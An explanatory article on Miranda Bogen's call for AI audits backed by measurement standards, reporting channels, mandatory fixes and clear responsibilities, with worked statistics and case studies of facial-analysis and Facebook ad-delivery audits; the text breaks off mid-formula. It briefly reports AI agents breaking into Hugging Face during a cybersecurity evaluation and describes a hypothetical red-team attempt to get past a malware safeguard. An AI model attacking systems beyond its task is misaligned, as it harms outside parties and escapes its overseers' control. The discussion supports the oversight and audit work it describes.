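# Miranda Bogen's call for AI audits that change company behavior

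## What Miranda Bogen said and what an AI audit is

In an AI audit, an auditor checks an AI system, or the company behind it, against a stated standard or claim and reports a judgment. In the second half of 2026, the leading US AI developers began inviting outsiders to audit their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Miranda Bogen, who works on AI policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) in Washington and used to work at Meta, wants to know what happens when those outsiders find a problem.

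Broadband Breakfast, a news outlet that covers internet infrastructure and policy, framed the question this way on November 26 in a short article, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The article previews the outlet's own conference, an all-day event at the National Press Club on December 1, where Bogen was to sit on the opening panel. The outlet had been advertising the event since July in *Broadband and AI in the Next Congress* (2026). The preview's only quotation from Bogen is one she gave to a different publication two months earlier.

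### What is on record

The quotation comes from an article of September 15 in The Deep View, a technology news site. Outside testers can spot a model's faults before its release, Bogen told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, but they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She named four things that testing needs around it:

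- measurement standards
- channels for telling the relevant people outside the company about failed safety checks
- mandatory fixes, meaning a duty on the company to correct the faults that testers find
- a "clear allocation of responsibilities"

Without them, she said, evaluations risk "ending up as a checkbox exercise." The reporter paraphrased most of that list, quoting only the last item and the remark about checkboxes. Bogen added that finance and aviation had shown the limits of third-party assessment "time and again," but did not name a case. She still called outside testing "a critical piece of the puzzle."

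The phrase about audits that can change company behavior is therefore a headline. It summarizes her position fairly, but in the remarks Rubio-Licht printed, she speaks of "third-party assessments" and "external evaluation" and does not use the word "audit". That matters a little, because audits and evaluations are different.

Broadband Breakfast also drew on *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a Center for Democracy and Technology paper that Bogen wrote with two colleagues. According to the outlet, the paper warns of capture, in which assessors come to serve the interests of those they assess, and of "regulatory moats", rules whose cost or design shields established companies from competitors. It also says that most of the industry's proposals concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The outlet ends its preview by asking whether a House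 of Representatives under Democratic control will pair audits with mandatory fixes, who licenses and pays the auditors, and whether one framework can cover both catastrophes and everyday harms.

On December 1, Bogen was on a panel called "What Do We Have to Fear? AI and Catastrophic Risk" with Caroline Zier of OpenAI, Rachel Appleton of the AI company Reflection AI and Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast. Cat Zakrzewski of The Washington Post moderated. The next day, *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026) led with the panelists' warning that AI could make cyberattacks on critical infrastructure faster and harder to defend against. The part of the Broadband Breakfast article that non-subscribers can read lists Bogen among the speakers but does not quote her, so the September interview and CDT's publications remain the best evidence of her views.

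### Bogen, CDT and the autumn of 2026

Bogen has worked on both sides of the relationship she describes. She was a senior policy analyst at Upturn, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, according to *Miranda Bogen*, a biography from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. There she studied how machine learning affects civil rights and co-wrote research on how Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes. She then joined Facebook, now Meta, where she advised product teams on fairness as a policy manager for AI and machine learning and guided the company's responsible AI practices. That work included large-scale efforts to measure and reduce bias in AI products and to build company-wide governance procedures, according to *Miranda Bogen*, a profile from ITIF, a Washington think tank. She is now the founding director of CDT's AI Governance Lab and its chief technologist.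 The lab opened in fall 2023, and IAPP's *After Meta, Bankston furthers 'responsible AI development' with CDT* describes her as leading it alongside Kevin Bankston, another former Meta employee.

CDT is a nonpartisan nonprofit, founded in 1994, that campaigns for civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. It is based in Washington and has a second office in Brussels.

Her question became urgent in autumn 2026 because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked outside companies during tests. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-September, the general press was again covering the old argument about whether AI could escape human control, as in the Associated Press' *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026), and company leaders were calling for outside evaluators.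 Six companies then signed White House commitments that include independent audits, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported open questions about the state of the science and the testers' independence.

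### Evaluation, audit, assurance and third-party assessment

In January 2025, Bogen (2025) complained in *Assessing AI* that "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" are often used interchangeably and risk losing their meaning. She proposed asking what a given exercise is for. It may be meant to inform people about a system's characteristics and risks, judge whether the system or its safeguards are adequate, communicate the results to those who need them, or push a company to change its conduct. Nearly all the goals she collected from researchers and policymakers assume that a finding will lead the institution to reduce the risk, but people have very different ideas of how that will happen. She had already written in that report, well before the interview, that auditing is critical to identifying risks, "but mere identification is not the goal."

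An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Bogen gives the example of testing a model's toxicity. The testers write prompts, collect the model's answers and grade them. This produces a measurement, but someone has to decide what level is acceptable before anyone can judge whether the result is good or bad. METR, a research organization that has tested models in partnership with AI companies, said in 2024 that nobody should mistake this work for meaningful oversight.

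*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from CDT and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, defines an *audit* broadly, as a process for scrutinizing an AI system or the policies and processes around it. The word is more useful if it is kept for a check against something stated in advance, such as a law, a technical standard or the company's own claims. For example, academic researchers audited Pymetrics, a company that sells AI tools for hiring, by examining whether its claims about bias in its software were accurate. They then published what they found.

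*Assurance* means giving other people grounds for trust. Groves and colleagues use the British government's definition, which is measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. For instance, a company claims that it handles data in a certain way, and a reviewer verifies the claim for those who have to rely on it. Bogen reserves the term for work that generally involves some external validation. The British definition is wider and includes tools that companies use to assess themselves, so a promise of "assurance" does not necessarily mean that an outsider has checked anything.

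The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) uses *third-party assessment* as an umbrella term for all of this when someone other than the system's developer or deployer does it. The academics who measured the error rates of commercial facial analysis software were third-party assessors, though nobody had commissioned them. The term also covers the bodies in the 2026 proposals that CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveys: independent verification organizations, which are private organizations that certify models against specific claims or requirements; a single testing entity for the whole industry; a government office that approves systems before release; and evaluators who work inside the AI companies.

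The umbrella term obscures a distinction that older usage made. In their glossary, Groves and colleagues define a first-party check as a company's review of its own work, a second-party check as a review by someone under contract to the company, and a third-party check as a review by someone with no such contract. By these definitions, the auditors whom the AI companies have agreed to hire are second parties. In 2026, CDT called them third parties because they are outside the developer. The distinction is less clear in practice, according to both 2025 papers, and Bogen prefers to ask how much control the company keeps: whether it chooses which systems the reviewers see and which questions they may ask, whether it can withhold the findings, and whether the reviewers hope for more work from it.

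Two audits of hiring software show how much the answers can matter. HireVue, which sells AI assessments of video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to check its claims about bias. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and it included no statement on how much the company had influenced the description of the findings. In both this audit and one of pymetrics, the auditors worked with the company and examined a single system using definitions fixed beforehand. But the pymetrics researchers published their contract, protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid for the work through a research grant to their university, before it saw any results. The contract barred the company from editing the findings or limiting their circulation, except to protect proprietary information, which did not include the findings themselves. Bogen notes that other scholars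 still criticized the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.

Assessments also differ in scope. In the broadest, testers look for harms that nobody has listed yet. For example, OpenAI asked its red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, to look for novel risks in its 2024 model GPT-4o. In the narrowest, an assessor measures a single quantity and compares it with a threshold. Red-teaming can serve either purpose, which is why Bogen regards a bare requirement to "red-team" a model as too vague to be very useful. An audit in the strict sense is relatively narrow because it needs a standard to check against, and it can miss a harm that the standard leaves out.

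### Checking a model and checking a company

An audit may check a piece of technology or an organization. In what Groves and colleagues call a technical audit, the auditor examines an AI system's inputs and outputs for errors or bias. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a team or company has completed the required processes. Bogen draws the same distinction between evaluating "a particular AI artifact" and comparing a company's development practices with a published framework, such as the risk management guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

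The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI developers, focuses on models. It describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm or supplement what a company's internal teams have concluded about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on companies and calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading developers' safety and security practices.

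Neither kind of check can replace the other. A test result applies to the version of the model that the testers examined. Companies update their systems often, and Bogen points out that outsiders may not notice an important change. She asks assessors to state which version they examined. A review of the company can show whether staff ran the tests they had promised and what they did about a bad result. But a company could keep all its records in order and still release a model with a serious fault.

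The answer to Bogen's question also depends on whether the evaluators were checking the model or the company. If the fault is in the model, engineers can retrain it without the harmful data, adjust it with more human feedback, or put a filter around it, and the testers can then rerun the same test to see whether the fault is gone. Fixing a fault in the company means changing how people there work, such as who has the authority to delay a release. Rerunning the model test would not show whether the company had made that change.

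## Bogen and CDT's argument about what outside testing needs

Bogen did not lay out her case step by step, but the steps are easy to recover from the September interview and the two posts that CDT published the same day:

1. Outsiders find faults that a company's own staff miss or have reason to play down.
2. A finding reduces risk only when someone acts on it.
3. The outsiders cannot act on it themselves. Only the company can retrain the model, add a filter or delay the release, and all of these cost it time and money.
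4. Companies do not reliably pay that cost of their own accord.
5. Therefore, outside testing reduces risk reliably only where other rules connect a finding to a change in what the company does.

Bogen suggests those rules could include measurement standards, reporting channels, mandatory fixes and a clear allocation of responsibilities. She gave these four to Rubio-Licht as examples, and the Center for Democracy and Technology says effective assessment needs eight factors, so the list shouldn't be taken as complete.

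Most of the argument is hard to dispute. CDT prefers outsiders because they have fewer conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. The contested claim is that companies do not reliably act on what they learn. There is some evidence against it. Government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then dealt with them, according to Brundage and colleagues. No law required them to. Bogen's "can't change companies' behavior" is therefore too strong if read literally. But these developers had agreed to the tests, and when a developer ignores a finding, the public may never hear of it. The known successes are therefore weak evidence of how often companies fail to act.

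### One finding, followed to a decision

Suppose a company is about to release a model with a safeguard meant to stop it from writing working malware. An outside assessor tries 100 different prompts to get past the safeguard, and 3 succeed.

With all four requirements in place, handling the result is almost routine. A standard written beforehand describes how to run the test and allows at most 1 success in 100 attempts, so the model has failed. The assessor tells the company, a regulator, and the businesses that plan to build products on the model. The company must bring the failure rate within the limit before release. A named executive is responsible for the repair, the assessor for repeating the test, and the regulator for deciding whether the new result is good enough. Engineers add a second filter, the assessor tries again with fresh prompts, and the model goes on sale three weeks late.

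Without the measurement standard, the company can say that its safeguard works 97% of the time. The assessor can say that a patient attacker will get through, because if every attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 46% chance of at least one. Both statements are true, and there is no agreed limit to decide between them. The company might also hire a second assessor, who uses easier prompts and gets no successes. The present situation is similar. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors design their studies differently because they lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare.

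If there is a standard but no reporting channel, only the company learns that its model has failed. The company still has a duty to fix the fault, but the regulator who would enforce that duty doesn't know about the failure. Neither does a hospital about to build a service on the model, so it signs the contract. People who find security flaws in ordinary software have established places to report them and some legal protection when they do; general-purpose AI had no equivalent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. A reporting channel can keep some information private. Brundage and colleagues would send the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give everyone else a summary or a redacted version. They would also give legal protection to auditors who act in good faith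 and follow established practice.

If fixes aren't mandatory, the company can release the model even though everybody knows about the 3 successes. It may still repair the safeguard if customers complain or a newspaper covers the story, but that depends on how much those people care about malware and whether they have another supplier. Commenting on the interview, Rubio-Licht went further than the duty Bogen described and wrote that a lab whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it.

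A duty to fix also needs a definition of "fixed". A company that can see the assessor's prompts can block the three that worked without fixing the underlying weakness, so one precaution is to hide the prompts. AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has piloted a way of giving evaluators secure access, and three Google DeepMind researchers quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." A model could also pass a second test by luck. If it still let through 3% of attempts on average, it would have about a one-in-five chance of meeting the limit in 100 attempts. With 300 attempts and a limit of 3 successes, that chance falls to about 2%.

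Finally, if responsibilities aren't allocated, the company has a duty that nobody in it is assigned to carry out. The safety team might think the product team should delay the release, while the product team thinks customers can add their own filters. The assessor has delivered a report and moved on to another client, so nobody repeats the test.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to prevent this inside companies. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyzes the four responsibilities that the code requires developers to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities the staff, money, information and computing power they need. In the malware case, an executive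 would own the repair, but the code would not determine who outside the company repeats the test or judges the result. An assessment prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a more general tool, a responsibility assignment matrix, which is a table that matches each task to the people who must do it or answer for it. The prototype's designers also wanted every assessment to end in concrete recommendations for improvement.

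### What 3 failures in 100 show

The requirement for measurement standards is the hardest to meet because the quality of a standard depends on the quality of its test. CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Even if the assessor's 100 prompts were a random sample of all the prompts attackers might use, 3 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the assessor thought of the prompts, and attackers will think of others, share the ones that work and build on them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safeguards that block a direct request may fail against an indirect one, and that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different people start to probe the system.

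Another issue is construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One of the Forum's examples is a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure the ability to create a biological weapon or just a good grasp of microbiology. Another is the "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking puzzle with a hidden token to find. A model that does well may be able to attack real networks, or it may just be good at puzzles. In the malware case, the assessor has to decide whether to count a program as a success if it runs but any antivirus software would catch it. Depending on that decision, the same 100 transcripts could give 3 successes, none, or 10.

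Repeating a test should at least catch mistakes, but it is hard to do. Small changes in a prompt can change the answer, as can the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Frontier models can also respond differently to the same prompt at different times. Someone repeating a test may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum says these are often difficult to get.

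Even a sound result describes how a model behaves in a test, while the people at risk encounter it in a product. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) concluded that evaluations alone cannot determine whether these models and the applications built on them are safe in real-world conditions. The malware test would not show, for example, what happens when a customer connects the model to a tool that runs code automatically. More access would not necessarily help, either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that evaluators can be inside a company and still produce results that nobody can use.

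AI systems are also evolving faster than the means of evaluating them, according to Krywko's September 2026 Scientific American article, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the malware safeguard, that could mean a new test whenever the company updates its filter. Automated tests could do some of this cheaply, but a skilled person looking for new ways to bypass the safeguard would still need time.

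### The views of people who do assurance work

If measurement is this difficult, the competence of the people doing it matters a great deal. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts who had worked on AI auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. They asked what AI assurance is meant to achieve, what role a profession of outside assessors could play, and what would make AI assurance work well.

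The interviewees broadly agreed that the purpose of an assessment is to check claims about performance and risk by evaluating both AI systems and the organizations behind them. They also agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and risk management experience, but not on how much of each or how to apply it. Some wanted technical standards or risk frameworks to make their work clearer and more consistent, while others had found that standards narrow an assessment and limit what it can achieve. This disagreement complicates Bogen's first requirement. A standard that specifies exactly how to run the malware test makes 3 successes meaningful, but it may also discourage the assessor from following up something odd that the standard does not cover.

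Interviewees supported accrediting assessors but disagreed about who should do it, and some feared that certificates would not make the work consistent enough to be more effective. They expected regulation and market forces to be the profession's main drivers. As the British and American governments moved towards deregulation in 2025, Groves and colleagues recommended showing clients how assurance serves their business as well as public accountability. That is realistic, but an assessor who sells the service as good for business will find it harder to deliver a result that delays a product.

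Fifteen interviews with assurance practitioners are good evidence of how they see their work, but they cannot show whether assurance makes AI systems safer. The interviewees also stand to benefit from more assurance.

### Capture, moats and missing harms

Bogen and her CDT colleagues warn that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people", or overlook the most consequential risks and the harms that affect people most. Their example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

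This can happen through capture, even without a bribe. The assessor of the malware safeguard may hope for a job at the company or an invitation to test the next model, and may come to feel that 3 in 100 is not so bad. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies choose.

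The most detailed recent criticism concerns the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that promotes independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that many of its members have overlapping staff, former AI company employees in senior posts, and funding from the same circle of donors. He names CDT as an exception. After people involved in the project pointed him to the group's independence rules, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He added that the rules allow donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation today. This is evidence that members have the opportunity and motive to soften findings, but it does not show that any member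 has done so.

To close some of these gaps, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and new ways to pay auditors. Outside testers' hope of being invited back is harder to remove while companies choose their own testers.

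CDT also warned about regulatory moats, Broadband Breakfast reported. Some audit costs, such as preparing records and giving outsiders secure access to a model, do not shrink in proportion to the size of the company. A firm with billions in revenue can easily absorb them, while a small competitor may have to give up. One defense is a size threshold. An Illinois law, for example, will require audits from 2028 only for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a threshold does not address the advantages that come with the certificate. Brundage and colleagues see it as a benefit that companies that pass rigorous audits will have an advantage in government procurement and may have evidence to use in court. That is a fair reward for care if the audit is good, but if it is a formality, the certificate keeps competitors out and helps a careless company defend itself against the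 people it has harmed.

CDT's worry that the industry's focus on catastrophic risk leaves out civil rights applies to the Frontier Model Forum's report, which deals with severe harms such as help with making biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues cover a wider range of risks, including misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Under their categories, ranking disabled job applicants lower would have to count as unintended behavior, and an auditor might not think to test for it. The malware test would not find this bias, and a company that passed could still advertise its model as independently tested.

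### Three other views of the outsider's role

Brundage and colleagues share much of Bogen's diagnosis, including her fear of a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to examine a developer's security, its decision-making, and the models it uses only internally, as well as the products it sells. They grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1, the best of current practice, is their baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and get a fuller view of the company. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. In the malware case, a low-level audit might establish that the safeguard had failed, but it might take a higher-level one to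 establish whether the company's staff already knew.

They differ from Bogen over what happens next. None of their eight design principles is about correcting faults; the nearest is that audit reports should contain recommendations. They say auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them, but the incentives they propose come largely from insurers and government buyers. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It could discipline a lazy auditor by withdrawing its accreditation, but that would not make a developer fix its model.

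The Frontier Model Forum leaves more to the companies. It says that outsiders may apply their own methods as well as check the company's, but that their work does not replace internal safety work. The developer uses the results to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because internal teams know their systems far better than outsiders can. But in the malware case, the same people would set the release date and weigh the 3 successes against it.

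A company could also set up an internal audit function like those at banks. Its auditors would be employees, but they would report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. They would have permanent access to the company's records and could check six months later whether anyone had repaired the safeguard, which outside testers can seldom do. However, the board could ignore them in private. Internal auditors would therefore help with Bogen's allocation of responsibilities, but they could not provide a channel for reporting outside the company.

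### Are mandatory fixes premature?

One objection to Bogen's list is that it would have the law enforce results that the science cannot yet support. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. In the malware example, a model whose true failure rate was exactly 1 in 100, and so within the limit, would still exceed the limit in about a quarter of tests of 100 attempts. Under a duty to fix, the company would then delay a release because of bad luck. Worse, once a test has legal consequences, companies have a reason to train their models to pass it, and a poor test written into law may outlast the models it was designed for.

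The best reply is that certifying a model as safe is very different from showing that a safeguard has failed. A certificate makes a claim about everything the model might do, while a few examples are enough to show a failure. Three working pieces of malware prove that people can beat the safeguard, however the assessor chose the prompts. AISI's caution is about certificates, and in the same passage it calls independent evaluations a critical part of encouraging companies to do their best on safety. The uncertainty about the exact rate is also manageable, since a failed test could lead first to a larger test. A thousand attempts would almost always distinguish a model with half the permitted failure rate from one with three times that rate.

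Waiting for the science to mature would also be a mistake, because companies are releasing models now and have little reason to pay for better tests when the results have no consequences. Bogen asked for standards and mandatory fixes together, and each makes the other more useful.

So the objection is strong against a law that requires a model to achieve some overall safety score, but weak against a duty to repair a specific safeguard that someone has shown does not work. But starting with such duties favors harms that are easy to demonstrate, and some of the harms that worry CDT are not. Givens recalled in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) that when advocates asked why New York's hiring law did not cover disability, they heard that such discrimination would be too hard to measure.

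## Outside audits of facial analysis and Facebook's advertising

Some discrimination by software is easy enough to measure. Before New York passed its hiring law, academics had measured it in two kinds of commercial product, facial analysis and Facebook advertising, without the companies' consent. The facial analysis companies improved their software within months, although no law required them to. Facebook took three years to change how it delivers ads, and did so as part of a settlement with the US government.

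### Facial analysis before and after an audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that label a photographed face male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold them as online services. Anyone could submit a photograph and get a label back, so the researchers did not need the companies' help.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed better photographs because 79.6% and 86.2% of the people in two existing test collections were lighter-skinned, so a product could often fail on darker faces and still score well. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe skin type, and calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned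 men.

The average error rates hid large differences between groups. Microsoft's product mislabeled about 6% of all the faces but 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. IBM's product had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*, 34.7%, while no product mislabeled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first paper came out (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They used the same photographs and added products from two more companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates in percent, with the first audit's result before the arrow.

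| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Amazon (only tested in 2018) | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Kairos (only tested in 2018) | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

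Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies named in the first audit had released updates within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's product misclassified almost a third of the darker-skinned women.

IBM had run its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the labels that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every label. There was no agreed way to score the test, so a company could report that it had nearly eliminated the errors when outside researchers had measured a drop of about half.

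### Whether publicity was the cause

There is a good case that naming the companies led them to improve. All three improved in the same few months, most of all for the group the audit had singled out. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, could read the same news coverage and had good reason to check their own products, but in August 2018 their error rates were similar to those of the named companies before the audit.

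But this was not an experiment, since there were only five companies and the ones named were not chosen at random. The first round did not test the Amazon and Kairos products, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. Companies in this market were updating their software anyway, so some of the gains would probably have come without the audit. It is also unclear how far the gains extended beyond the test. Official portraits are well lit and the subject usually faces the camera, so a product could do well on them and still do badly on security camera images.

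The circumstances also favored a quick repair. The researchers had shown the companies their results before publication, and customers could easily compare the error rates of rival products. Most importantly, labeling more faces correctly improved the software the companies were selling, so they lost nothing by making the repair.

Even so, two researchers with no contract and no legal power very probably got three large companies to correct a fault sooner than they otherwise would have. This is a counterexample to Bogen's claim, read strictly, that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools. Her claim holds up better if it means that outside testers cannot do so reliably, since Amazon and Kairos had not made a comparable correction and IBM could stop halfway.

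The companies later went further, though the audit was at most one of several causes. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon, which had disputed the 2019 findings, suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a federal law governed its use. In 2022, Microsoft said it would remove gender labels from its face analysis service. The research had helped make bias in these products a public issue, but the companies gave up customers only under pressure from the national debate about policing.

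### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

Facebook's advertising is harder to audit because outsiders cannot see the predictions and bids that determine who sees an ad. They can still buy ads and find out who sees them, as Ali, Korolova and colleagues did in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), spending more than $8,500 on Facebook campaigns. Bogen, then at Upturn, was one of the six authors.

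An advertiser can choose a perfectly neutral audience and still reach a skewed one:

1. The advertiser writes the ad, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in the United States.
2. Each time Facebook has a chance to show an ad to someone in that audience, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person.
3. Facebook usually places the bids on the advertiser's behalf. In choosing the winner, it also considers how likely people are to respond to the ad and how relevant it expects this person to find it.
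4. The ad therefore wins more often among the kinds of people whom Facebook expects to respond.

Suppose an employer offers $1 per click for an ad about lumber jobs, and Facebook predicts that a man has a 2% chance of clicking and a woman 1%. Leaving aside the quality score, the ad is worth 2 cents in the auction for the man and 1 cent in the auction for the woman. A shoe ad worth 1.5 cents in both auctions loses the man's and wins the woman's, so only the man sees the job ad, even though the employer wanted to reach both people.

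Competition can skew the audience too. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women. Ali and colleagues ran one ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest.

### How the researchers isolated Facebook's part

To separate the effect of an ad's content from that of competition, Ali and colleagues gave the ads in each later comparison the same budget, ran them at the same time and aimed them at the same kind of audience. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male on average, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female. When the researchers then removed the text, headline and image and put them back in different combinations, the image made by far the largest difference.

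The bodybuilding ad's skew toward men was there from the start, which suggests that Facebook hadn't learned it from men clicking on the ad. When the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

In one test, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine photographs 98% transparent, so that they looked like blank white squares on Facebook but a computer could still read the image data. Among all US users, the audience was about 58% male for ads with masculine images and 44% male for ads with feminine images. In a narrower audience, the gap was smaller, 43% against 39%, but still statistically significant. Facebook was evidently classifying the images automatically and using the result to choose who saw the ads.

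Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists containing only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others, so Facebook's report on where people saw the ad indicated their race. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, in case people in one area had different tastes in housing.

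They then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five images for each. The audience for the lumber job ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. At the extremes, ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The audience for some housing ads was over 72% Black, while for others it was only 51% Black.

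These results show that stopping advertisers from choosing a discriminatory audience is not enough. They come from particular ads that the researchers had set to attract clicks, and they do not measure the average skew of job or housing ads on Facebook or establish that Facebook broke the law.

### What the research did and what the lawsuits did

The first legal challenges concerned advertisers' choices about whom to target. In 2016, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, bought housing ads that excluded people by "ethnic affinity". The National Fair Housing Alliance and others then sued. In March 2019, Facebook settled several such cases by agreeing to stop offering targeting by age, gender or ZIP code for ads about housing, jobs and credit. This was a substantial change, but it would not have removed the skew that Ali and colleagues found, because their ads had not used discriminatory targeting.

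A separate government case did cover delivery. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it began in August 2018, when an official at the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint about both targeting and delivery. HUD formally charged Facebook with discrimination on March 28, 2019. Ali and colleagues published their paper that April, so it cannot have started the case, but it did provide evidence. Facebook had responded to the charge by saying that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery systems discriminated, and the paper showed how they could.

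Publication did not lead Facebook to correct the delivery system. The company, by then called Meta, negotiated with the government for three years. The Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement together on June 21, 2022, and a court approved the settlement six days later. Meta denied all wrongdoing. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, Damian Williams, the US attorney in Manhattan, said Meta would change its delivery system to address algorithmic discrimination "for the first time".

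The civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for Meta. A court case was a more serious threat. Meta had until December 2022 to build a system the government considered adequate. If it failed, the settlement would lapse and the government would take the company to court.

Facebook probably resisted longer than the facial analysis companies because the fault was more central to its business. Its auction makes money by predicting who will respond to an ad, and the settlement required the company to override some of those predictions.

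The government also fixed a problem that the earlier settlement had left. In 2019, Facebook had modified a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, renaming it Special Ad Audiences. Researchers later found that the new version still produced demographic bias. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop offering the tool for housing ads. Meta decided to retire it for job and credit ads too, which Cormican (2022) announced for the company in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*.

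### The Variance Reduction System and its reviewer

The system that Meta built is called the Variance Reduction System (VRS). It compares the people who could have seen an ad with the people who did. For each ad, Meta calculates

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions|

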